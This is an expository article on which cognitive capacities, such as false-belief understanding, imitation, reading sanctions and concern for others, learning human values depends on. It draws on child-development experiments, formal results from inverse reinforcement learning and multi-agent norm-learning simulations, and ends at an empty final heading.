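# Which cognitive capacities does learning human values depend on?

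## What it means for value learning to depend on a capacity

Value learning means coming to predict, apply or be moved by what people want and what they believe is right. Psychologists study it mostly in children, and they have proposed several capacities that may make it possible: understanding that other people can be mistaken, copying others, reading approval and disapproval, and caring how others fare. Students of human development have long asked which of these a learner needs, and for which part of value learning. The question now extends to machines because language models (neural networks that developers train to predict text, and then to answer and act as the developers want) discuss right and wrong fluently, though they learn very differently from children.

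In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) had three-year-olds watch an adult play an unfamiliar game called "daxing". The adult put a block on a board and pushed it with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter at the far end. The adult also lifted one side of the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but presented this as a mistake. A puppet named Max then announced that he was going to dax, and lifted the board. The children often objected, some of them in words like "It does not go like this!" Three-year-olds seldom objected to the same movement when the adult had shown both ways as equally acceptable. So the children who objected had learned that lifting the board is wrong in daxing, even though it gets the block into the gutter, and were not just defending a favourite way of moving blocks. What did they need in order to learn that?

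### Three things called value learning

The answer depends on which of the child's achievements we mean. The child can predict that the adult wants to get the block into the gutter with the bat. The child can also apply a standard to a puppet, although nobody has said anything about puppets. The standard also motivates the child, who interrupts somebody else's play over a mistake that doesn't affect the child.

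Adults can often predict what other people value, apply those values to new cases, or be moved by them without doing all three. A confidence trickster predicts very well what his victims want but doesn't care whether they get it. A diplomat may apply a foreign court's etiquette to a new seating problem while privately thinking the etiquette absurd. A person who sincerely wants to respect a neighbour's mourning customs may still misjudge what they require. A claim like "children need theory of mind to learn values" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify whether "learn" means predicting, applying or being moved.

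Predicting and applying are the easiest to confuse. A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not, which a community upholds through its responses. People mostly do what their norms permit, so a learner who only tracks what usually happens will look much like one who has grasped what ought to happen. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, compare expectations about what usually happens to a weather forecast. If it rains on a day that was forecast to be dry, the mistake is in the forecast, but if Max lifts the board when the rules forbid it, the mistake is Max's. Good behaviour alone doesn't show that a learner has grasped a norm. A toddler who moves a pawn one square forward has acted in accordance with the rules of chess, probably without following any. Researchers therefore put great weight on whether learners protest against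 other people's mistakes.

Some psychologists doubt that the game of daxing is a good model of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, and that children first meet norms in practical dealings with other people, where the norms are negotiable. If so, daxing shows that young children can apply a standard, but not how they acquire the standards that govern sharing or hitting.

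### Four candidate capacities

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Its best-known test is the false-belief task, and the standard version is the story of Sally and Anne, which Leslie (2000) retells. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally wants the marble and believes it is still there. A child who says "the box" has reported where the marble is. The test requires a false belief because, if Sally's belief were true, the child could answer correctly from its own knowledge without considering hers. Most children start to pass at around four.

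Understanding other people's beliefs and desires matters for learning values because people excuse or blame one another according to what they meant to do. As Lane (2010) points out, holding someone responsible for a violation involves appreciating that beliefs and desires guided what that person did. A traveller who walks off with your suitcase because she thinks it is hers has not stolen it, and an observer who cannot represent her mistaken belief will have trouble seeing why.

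Learning values may depend on imitation because so much of what communities require has no visible effect. Children copy actions even when they can see that the actions are useless, which psychologists call over-imitation. Horner and Whiten (2005) reported an experiment on this in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of a box and poked a stick into the hole beneath, where it only struck a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was transparent, so it was visible that the actions at the top achieved nothing. Children aged three and four copied the useless actions with both boxes, while young chimpanzees copied them with the opaque box and left them out with the transparent one.

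People also copy useless actions outside the laboratory. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a transparent box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo and had an experimenter, posing as a visitor, open it using some useless actions. Of the 100 children and adults who saw this, 84 went on to perform some or all of those actions, compared with 18 of 121 who had seen no demonstration. The visitors may have copied because they thought the extra steps did something, because they wanted to be like the person they had watched, or because they thought the box ought to be opened that way. Only the last would be learning a norm. The usual scoring does little to separate these explanations. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, note that it typically records whether a child reproduced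 an action but not how often or in what order, although these details can be essential in a prayer or a formal bow.

A third route is through sanctions, meaning any cost that others impose for breaking a norm, from a frown to exclusion. Infants have many opportunities to learn from them. By their first birthday, they both help and hit other people, and their families respond with strong signals of encouragement and disapproval (Dahl and Srinivasan, 2026, in *Moral Development*). But to learn from a frown, a child must notice it, work out which behaviour prompted it (such as hitting, shouting or standing too near the baby), and act differently next time. Together, these abilities make up normative competence.

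The remaining capacity to consider is concern for others. Dahl and Srinivasan trace it back to newborns, who cry more when they hear another newborn cry, and by the age of two most children sometimes try to comfort a person in distress. Concern is an obvious candidate for explaining why a standard motivates people. It may also help children tell one kind of standard from another, and the evidence for this comes from the moral/conventional distinction.

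The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators told children about one child hitting another, or about a child who wears pyjamas to school, and asked whether the act was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, they then asked whether it would still be wrong if the person in charge said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong in another place or at another time, and why. By their fourth birthday, most children said that hitting would be wrong even without a rule, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only if a rule forbade it. Earlier, Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had supposed that small children see all rules alike, as adult commands. A child who had learned only that certain acts bring disapproval would have no obvious reason to make this distinction, although adults may well scold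 differently for hitting than for pyjamas, and an attentive child could notice that. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt also dispute where the line falls, arguing that people outside the West treat a much wider range of acts as moral violations.

### Four senses of "depends on"

The claim that value learning depends on one of these capacities could mean that the capacity is *necessary in principle*, so that no learner could get from the evidence to the conclusion without it. When Sally returns and reaches into the empty basket, an observer who ignores her beliefs must conclude that she wanted an empty basket. To infer her desire from her action, any observer has to assume something about her beliefs, whether the observer is a child, an ape or a computer.

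A weaker claim is that the capacity is *necessary for human development*, meaning that children do not learn human values without it, though a learner with other resources might. A still weaker claim is that the capacity is *helpful*, making learning faster or more reliable without being required. Or the capacity and value learning may be *coincident*, appearing at about the same age because both depend on something else, such as language or memory, with neither contributing to the other.

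Theories of moral development differ over which capacities value learning depends on, and how, though they seldom put it in these terms. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe an account by Cecilia Heyes on which infants begin to learn norms with the same statistical learning they use for everything else, and develop real normative thought only later, with the help of theory of mind, language and cultural learning. On this account, theory of mind is a foundation of the later thought but not a prerequisite for the early learning. Other accounts start from feelings such as sympathy and resentment, or from doing things together. Schmidt and Rakoczy argue that many of these accounts are too vague to yield competing predictions, and that it is still largely unclear which early abilities are real prerequisites for understanding norms.

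### What each kind of evidence can establish

Most of the available evidence is correlational. Children who do well on false-belief tasks also do well on some test of moral judgment. This could be because understanding false beliefs is necessary for moral judgment to develop in humans, because it merely helps, or by coincidence. Adjusting for age and language makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't show which ability influences the other. Moral judgment can influence mind-reading. Four-year-olds, like adults, are more likely to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, so their judgment of the act affects what they think the agent meant.

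A training study can test whether a capacity helps with value learning or merely coincides with it. Researchers teach some children to reason about false beliefs, spend as long teaching a comparison group something else, and then test both groups on intent-based moral judgment, which means judging an act by what the agent meant or believed and not only by its outcome. If the trained group improves more, the capacity helps, but it may not be necessary, because untrained children might have learned to make these judgments another way. A null result is harder to interpret, because the lessons may have been too short or the children may already have known enough.

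A claim that one capacity is necessary for another can be refuted by a dissociation, a case in which one is present and the other absent. If a single child learns norms without understanding false beliefs, then learning norms does not require understanding false beliefs. One sound case refutes necessity for human development, and also necessity in principle, because a capacity that every possible learner needs is one that every child needs. Children who have both capacities, or neither, cannot prove necessity, however many are found. A child who understands false beliefs but learns no norms shows only that this understanding is not sufficient for learning norms. Even a dissociation that refutes necessity leaves open whether the missing capacity helps those who have it.

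It is hard to find a sound case. A child may fail the Sally-Anne task because the story is long, or because it is hard not to blurt out where the marble is. According to The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, Debbie Zaitchik introduced a suitable control in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its original place, Anne moves it, and the child must say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, just as Sally's belief is, but the child doesn't have to think about anyone's beliefs to answer. A child who fails both versions may have no particular trouble with beliefs. The test of norms needs the same care, because a child who watches Max's blunder in silence may be shy.

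Daxing looks like a dissociation, since three-year-olds correct the puppet at an age when most of them would fail the Sally task. This is fair reason to doubt that children must understand false beliefs before they can learn a game's rules. But these findings come from different groups of children, and the ones who protested could be the ones who would have passed. Even if the same children both protested and failed, the conclusion would be narrow. A child who doesn't yet understand false beliefs may still understand wants and intentions, which are a good part of theory of mind, and Max's intention to play matters to the child's verdict. Evidence from adults is also limited, because an adult who loses a capacity through brain injury and keeps his grasp of norms can do without that capacity now but may have needed it to learn them.

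Comparisons between species follow the same logic, but they are harder to interpret because species differ in many ways at once. If an animal learned norms without the capacity, the capacity would not be necessary in principle. If an animal lacks both, the two may be connected. Chimpanzees, for example, seem to lack both over-imitation and the enforcement of norms on behalf of others, but they also lack language and much else, which could explain the lack of enforcement instead.

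If a machine without some capacity predicts what people want, or applies their norms correctly to new cases, then that capacity is not necessary in principle for that part of value learning, given the data the machine had. Children may still need it. A machine's failure is very weak evidence that a capacity is necessary, because the next design may succeed without it. It is hard to establish that a successful machine lacks the capacity, since training may have produced it without anyone intending it. It is also hard to establish that the machine has moral competence, which means giving answers because of the morally relevant considerations, and not just moral performance, which means giving those answers for any reason.

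### Why a machine trained on text is a different learner

Developers build a language model in two stages. They first give a neural network an enormous quantity of text, split into words and pieces of words, and have it assign a probability to every possible next piece. After each prediction, a procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. In the second stage, developers supply examples of good answers, have people or other models rate the network's output, often against written principles, and set tasks whose results a program can check. This further training adjusts the weights to favour output that scores well.

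A child has to work out what people want and what they won't tolerate from faces, tones of voice and half-explained actions. Much of the text a model learns from was written by people who had already worked this out. A novel might state that a character took the wrong suitcase by mistake, and advice columns give reasons along with their verdicts. A model might therefore learn which verdicts go with which descriptions without making the inferences a child has to make, and so not need a capacity that children need. But stories are easier to predict for a reader who keeps track of what each character believes, so learning to predict text may instead produce something like theory of mind. Without further argument, we can conclude that a machine needs a capacity children need only if that capacity is necessary in principle. For example, if inferring desire from behaviour requires an assumption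 about belief, a model that makes the inference must get that assumption from somewhere, even if it gets it ready-made from the text.

Sanctions also work differently for children and models. To learn from a mother's frown, a child has to notice it and find out what caused it. When a rater marks down an answer, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make that answer less likely, and the model doesn't need to detect the disapproval or connect it with what it did. A model trained this way could behave well but be unable to learn from a new community's disapproval.

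## Formal results: what must be assumed to infer values from behaviour

Children and machines have to work out what people want largely from what people do. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. This is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but nobody knows how to write down a reward function for scrambling an egg. The inverse problem is to observe a person who already scrambles eggs and find a reward function that would explain what they do.

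Economists have long worked on nearly the same problem under another name, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

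Work on inferring values from behaviour usually assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The most common version assumes that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones, and more reliably when the difference is bigger. Under that assumption, a driver who keeps taking the coast road probably likes it. The formal results below concern what happens when an observer drops the assumption or gets it wrong. They are most relevant to predicting what people want, and only later work in the same tradition deals with applying norms or being motivated by them.

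### One behaviour, any number of motives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains everything that comes between wanting and doing, including skill, forgetfulness, bias and false beliefs. A policy π specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so that they can study the problem of inferring values separately from that of gathering evidence.

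Even then, the observer can't tell what the person wants. Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone can't rule out any motive. A woman who eats at the vegetarian cafe every day may love it and be good at getting what she wants, or she may hate it and be so bad at getting what she wants that she goes there anyway.

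Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences in the same order, so confusing the two reward functions does no harm. Some ambiguities disappear if we can watch a rational person act in enough different environments. But more environments may not help when we don't know the planner, because someone who is perverse in one environment may be perverse in all of them.

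The obvious reply is that perverse explanations are far-fetched, and that a sensible observer prefers simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they describe three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour at all:

- (p_π, 0): the person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
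- (p_g, R_π): the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else, and a "greedy" planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the signs are reversed, so the person dislikes everything they do and always picks the worst action available.

All three explanations are about as simple as possible. In any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. Each degenerate explanation adds only a few lines of code to the policy. The sensible explanation, whatever it is, also has an opposite that is about equally simple. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p does with any reward function what p does with its negative.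 This adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the woman loves the cafe or hates it.

The argument depends on what we count as a short program. Someone could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. For example, it would have to include the finding from one experiment that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the negative result holds without it, because a preference for simplicity gives no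 reason to choose the sensible explanation over its mirror image if the two are equally complex.

Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires an assumption about how they turn wants into actions, and no amount of behaviour can supply that assumption. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is behaviour too. The same words could come from an honest person or from a habitual liar who wants something else. To treat "I'd love a doughnut" as evidence that someone wants a doughnut, the learner must make the modest assumption that people mostly mean what they say.

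The theorem doesn't determine which assumption to make or show that a learner needs a human-like theory of mind. The assumption that people usually do what gets them what they want rules out the explanation that the woman hates the lunch she eats every day, without referring to beliefs. Ruling out the greedy explanation requires a further assumption about wants, perhaps that people mostly care about outcomes and not about making particular movements. A learner could make both assumptions without representing anyone's beliefs separately from the facts.

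People judge one another's motives and lapses, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so some of these assumptions may be local and taught. Not all of them can be taught, because a child has to interpret her teachers before she can learn from them.

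### Inferring beliefs and wants together

A planner includes any false beliefs the person holds, and a small example shows how much these can matter. The situation comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), but the numbers here are illustrative. Someone walks towards a noodle shop that is closed. Before seeing this, we think they are equally likely to prefer noodles or the vegetarian cafe. The probability that they take this path is 0.9 if they want noodles and think the shop is open, 0.1 if they want noodles but know it is closed, and 0.3 if they want the cafe.

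An observer who can't represent false beliefs has to treat the walker as knowing that the shop is closed. The probability of this path for a noodle lover is then 0.1, and Bayes' rule gives

P(noodles | path) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25.

Another observer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the walker believes the shop is open. For this observer, the probability that a noodle lover takes the path is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and so

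P(noodles | path) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.71.

The two observers saw the same walk and started with the same opinion of the walker's tastes, but they reached opposite conclusions. The estimate of the walker's belief doesn't have to be very accurate, because noodles become the better guess as soon as the observer assigns "thinks it's open" a probability above 0.25.

Economists often reason like the observer who answered 0.25. They assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, but without some such restriction there are far too many unknowns. By their count, a problem with ten situations and three possible actions in each has 321 unknown quantities describing the person's patience, wants and beliefs, while the person's behaviour supplies only 20 numbers. If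 we already know what people want, we can sometimes infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could then infer from the directions of the serves how each player thought serving to one side or the other affected the chance of winning.

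The noodle shop example doesn't show that a learner must, in principle, represent false beliefs, because an observer could also get 0.71 from statistics alone. Suppose an observer has watched hundreds of people walk past closed shops and has been told afterwards what each of them wanted. It might then know that 74 per cent of noodle lovers take the path, and could do the second calculation without any idea why they take it. This method fails when the evidence about belief changes. If the walker read the "closed" sign an hour ago, an observer who represents beliefs will lower the 0.8 and revise the answer, but one who knows only the overall frequency has no reason to change it, unless it has also collected statistics on people who read signs. Representing beliefs separately is therefore very helpful, because it lets an observer deal with new combinations of circumstances without having seen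 each one before.

Evans and colleagues built a statistical model that infers beliefs, biases and preferences together. Its agents walk around a small grid of streets with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. A candidate explanation of an agent's walk specifies how much the agent values each place, which shops it believes are open, how noisily it chooses, and how steeply it discounts the future. The discounting is hyperbolic, so an agent may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes. Some agents foresee this weakness and take a longer route to the cafe to avoid temptation, while others take the shortest route, pass a doughnut shop and give in. The model computes how probable the observed walk is under each candidate explanation, then uses Bayes' rule to compute how probable each explanation is given the walk.

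In one test, an agent made three trips and ended up with doughnuts on two and at the cafe on the third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. The detour on the cafe trip is hard to explain unless the agent was avoiding temptation, and temptation also explains the doughnuts. A version of the model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, and could account for the cafe trip only as noise.

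Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent matched the model's inference that the agent preferred the cafe. With a margin of error of seven points, this isn't clearly a majority. But it is evidence against the idea that people just count choices, because then nearly everybody should have said doughnuts. A different experiment is more informative about beliefs. People saw a single trip, with no information about what the agent knew, and wrote their own explanations. Many mentioned false beliefs unprompted. One wrote that the agent had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. So people consider an agent's false beliefs when they infer its preferences, at least when the situation is as familiar as choosing lunch.

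### Can a machine learn how people go wrong?

Evans and colleagues wrote the biases into their model by hand. Real people have more biases than anyone could list, so it would help if a machine could learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with a neural network in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still needed some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

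They tested the method on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids containing rewards and penalties. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted or gave in to temptation, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. A network inferred the rewards from their behaviour, and was scored on how much real reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred ones. Averaged over all the simulated people, a network that assumed perfect planning scored 67 per cent of the maximum, and one that assumed noisy rationality scored about 80. A network that learned how the people planned scored about 86 per cent when it started out as a nearly optimal planner, about 90 when it was given the rewards in some tasks, and about 3 without either kind of help. A learner without assumptions can therefore fail almost completely in practice, whereas the theorem shows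 only that it has no guarantee of success.

The overall findings were mixed. When the simulated person planned perfectly, a conventional planning algorithm with the correct model scored 98 per cent, while the networks that learned the planner scored about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of neural planners reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. They tested only simulated people and left inferring beliefs to future work. Their system and that of Evans and colleagues are now outdated as engineering. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) continues the approach by training a system directly to recover the reward behind behaviour, however poor the behaviour is. It still starts from the premise that a method must either assume how people turn wants into behaviour or learn this from data. Supervised learning requires examples in which someone already knows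 what the person wanted, so the examples themselves contain the assumption.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the standard assumptions about behaviour still let an observer draw the right conclusions. If the observer assumes that people plan perfectly, no departure from perfect planning is guaranteed to be harmless. If the observer instead assumes noisy rationality, the observer will still learn which behaviour would serve the person best, provided the person tries every action sometimes and chooses the best ones most often. But under all the standard assumptions, the observer can draw wrong conclusions after misjudging how much the person discounts the future or where the person's actions lead.

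*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then showed that even a tiny error of either kind can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The result about where actions lead is the closest formal counterpart to false belief. If the walker plans with a mistaken map of the town and the observer interprets the walk with a correct one, the observer is wrong about where the walker thinks each step leads.

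These worst-case results show that a small error can lead to a very bad inference, but not that it is likely to. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the conventional algorithm scored 97.5 per cent with overconfident people, although it wrongly assumed that they judged the effects of their moves correctly. Their test was forgiving, because a machine could score well just by finding the best square and staying there. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the range of possible reward functions might avoid some of the worst cases, if we could be sure that the restricted range included the true function.

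More recent work has made the problem more precise but has not solved it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that almost any behaviour can be read as that of a noisily rational person with suitable wants. An observer who wrongly assumes this kind of rationality will still get a definite answer, and may find nothing in the behaviour to show that the answer is wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the question from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible when observers are unsure of that model. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier attempts to allow for human error assumed that people's behaviour stays fixed over time. But people learn, and the walker who finds the noodle shop closed on Monday may take another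 street on Tuesday even though their tastes haven't changed.

### From wants to norms

Knowing what each person wants isn't enough to know what people owe one another. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) propose a minimal set of capacities a child could use to learn how to weigh different people's interests. Its three parts correspond closely to predicting, applying and being moved.

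The learner first needs a way of representing how much one person cares about another. In the model, person i values an outcome at

U_i = (1 − γ_i) R_i + γ_i Σ_j α_ij R_j,

where R_i is i's own welfare in that outcome, γ_i is how much i cares about others in general, and α_ij is the weight that i gives to person j. The weights come mainly from principles such as favouring kin, favouring one's own group, returning favours and caring about everybody. Because the principles don't mention particular individuals, a learner who knows how much someone favours their kin can apply this to a cousin who has only just been born.

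The learner must also infer other people's weights from their behaviour, which the model does with Bayesian inference at two levels. It assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so observing one member provides some information about the rest. In a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, learners who mostly saw their relatives and their own group soon inferred those people's values but remained unsure about the other group's.

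Finally, the learner needs a reason to adopt any of these values, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest two. Learners bring their values closer to those of people they care about, beginning with whoever looks after them. They also adjust their principles to fit their affections, as a prejudiced father might on learning that his son is gay. In the simulations, when a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to someone chosen at random, concern for everyone came to outweigh favouring kin and group within about three generations. This shift took about ten generations when people formed attachments mostly to those they already met often. There was almost no change if learners did not adjust their principles to fit their affections.

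The simulations show that these capacities are enough to learn moral weights in a simplified world, but not that the set is minimal, since other sets might also be enough. The model assumes that learners can form attachments and are inclined to give other people's welfare some weight, so it doesn't test whether someone without concern for others could be moved by moral values. In the model, imitation is not enough, because copying particular acts doesn't teach a learner what to do for people or in situations they haven't been shown.

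The model has no variable for what other people believe. It calculates the value of an action from the actual probabilities of its outcomes, as if the person knew them. If a nurse gave a patient the wrong drug, thinking it was the right one, the model would infer that the nurse cares little about the patient. A child with only these capacities could learn a good deal about whom people favour, but would misjudge anyone who did harm by mistake.

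In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that learned rules from one another's punishments. The agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so the agents had difficulty connecting the illness with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who ate it, because punishment came sooner than illness. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the group's results further. This "silly rule" gave the agents more practice at enforcement, and they then enforced the useful rule better too.

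The result suggests one reason why communities might keep pointless rules, though it comes from a single artificial environment in which the experimenters chose the taboos. (Arbitrary rules also let experimenters test whether a language model can learn a norm it hasn't read about.) The agents weren't designed to represent what others believe. Their neural networks could have learned to do so during training, but the agents would have had little use for it, since they could see who had eaten a forbidden berry.

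Köster's agents learned about a taboo from its effects on their own rewards. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky et al., 2023) describes agents with something closer to normative competence. Each agent could observe every punishment in the group and used these observations to train a classifier that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they made the group better off. The classifier connects behaviour with the group's response without estimating what the offender believed.

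Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, came closer to attributing mental states. Their agents assume that most others obey shared rules while pursuing their own desires, and infer the rules from who complies and who doesn't. For example, if others keep walking past fruit they would like to eat, a rule against picking it becomes more probable. A newcomer can learn a group's rules quickly this way, and groups whose members start with different ideas of the rules can come to agree. The assumption that most people comply plays the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, since without it the agents couldn't tell whether others were following a rule or just didn't want the fruit.

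These agents represent what others want, and they may be uncertain about the rules, but they don't represent others as mistaken about the world. In their games, everyone can see the current state of the world, so nobody can have a false belief about where the fruit is. The results with these agents and the berry foragers make it unlikely that representing false beliefs is necessary in principle for learning to comply with rules or enforce them, at least when everyone can see whether somebody has broken one. None of the simulations includes a case where whether someone has broken a rule depends on what they believed, as with the traveller who takes the wrong suitcase by mistake.

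## Experiments with children: false belief and moral judgment

Nobody in the simulated societies broke a rule by honest mistake, but children often encounter such mistakes. A classmate might eat a child's sandwich, mistaking it for his own, or a helpful adult might throw out a drawing that looked like rubbish. To judge these acts as adults do, a child has to consider what the person believed. Psychologists have therefore asked whether children's moral judgments change when they begin to pass false-belief tasks.

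### The age at which children pass

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the original task in 1983. It has the same plot as the Sally and Anne story, but with a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out playing. Three-year-olds usually say Maxi will look where the chocolate is now. Most children answer correctly by four or five, though autistic children and children in some societies often pass later. *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* (Ochoa, Rodini and Moses, 2022) reports that 62 per cent of four-year-olds and 83 per cent of five-year-olds in one American sample passed a task of this kind.

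Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the early results from more than 50 studies in a 2001 meta-analysis. The psychologist Sobel cites it as strong evidence that children reason about their own past beliefs as well as they do about other people's. A three-year-old who opens a sticking-plaster box and finds a toy inside will often claim to have expected a toy. So younger children seem to have trouble with the idea of a mistaken belief, whoever holds it.

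Children may pass the false-belief test without understanding false beliefs. William Fabricius added a third box, which never contains chocolate, to the Maxi story. According to Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, young children then choose the box where Maxi left the chocolate half the time and the third box the other half. They may reason only that Maxi didn't see the move and will therefore go to the wrong place. With two boxes, that reasoning always gives the correct answer. Fabricius concludes that children don't really understand false beliefs until six or seven. If he is right, four-year-olds who pass know that Maxi is ignorant but not what he believes. Knowing that someone is ignorant may often be enough for moral judgment, since "he didn't know" is a good excuse.

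### The cupcake in the paper bag

Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011), in *The accidental transgressor*, told 162 children aged about three and a half, five and a half or seven and a half a story about a boy who helps his teacher clear the tables. He throws away a paper bag without knowing that another child's cupcake is inside. Children who failed a standard false-belief task were more likely to think the boy had bad intentions. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed were also more willing to punish him. D'Esterre, Rizzo and Killen (2019), in *Unintentional and intentional falsehoods*, found a similar link among 122 children aged four to ten who judged someone who made a false claim in good faith.

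But children who pass don't excuse the boy straight away. Most of the five-year-olds knew what he thought was in the bag, yet on average they rated his intentions as neutral, and only the oldest children rated them as good. His intentions are hard to judge because the children aren't told whether he would have kept the bag if he had known about the cupcake.

Ochoa and colleagues wrote stories that make the intention explicit. Bobby finds a kitten in one container and a skunk in another. In one version he says he wants to make Jacob happy by giving him the kitten, and in the other he says he wants to upset Jacob by giving him the skunk. The animals then swap places. Jacob gets the animal Bobby intended if Bobby sees the swap, and the other one if he doesn't. The 64 children, aged four and five, said what Bobby thought was in the container, whether he was being nice or mean, and whether he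 should get a treat, a timeout or nothing.

When Bobby knew where the animals were, children judged him by his intentions whether or not they understood false beliefs. When he was mistaken, only the five-year-olds who understood his mistake did so. Four-year-olds who had correctly said what Bobby believed judged his intentions no better than children who had got his belief wrong. Ochoa and colleagues then simplified the story to a single box and tested another 109 children. This time the four-year-olds who understood the mistake also judged Bobby by his intentions, but children who didn't understand it still did not.

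Those children's explanations suggest why. They often mentioned what Bobby wanted, but only 42 per cent of these remarks fitted the story, compared with 85 per cent among children who understood the mistake. Some seem to have assumed that Bobby knew about the skunk and concluded that he was being mean. This is the same error as inferring that someone who walks to a closed noodle shop doesn't want noodles. But the group's overall ratings looked more like guesses than a consistent error, so not all of these children can have reasoned this way.

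The comparison has a weakness. When Bobby knew where the animals were, his intention always matched the outcome, so a child could call him mean simply because Jacob got a skunk. When Bobby was mistaken, he had a false belief and his intention also conflicted with the outcome, and either could have caused the children's difficulty. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* (Fedra and Schmidt, 2018) provides better evidence that preschoolers use intentions, because it kept the outcome constant. In its second experiment, a puppet made a false statement that always led to harm, and four- and five-year-olds judged the statement more harshly when the puppet wanted the harm to happen.

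In both of Ochoa and colleagues' experiments, when Bobby was mistaken, children handed out treats and timeouts with little regard for what he had meant to do, even if they understood his mistake and had just judged his intentions correctly. The adults in the second experiment did take his intentions into account.

### From outcomes to intentions

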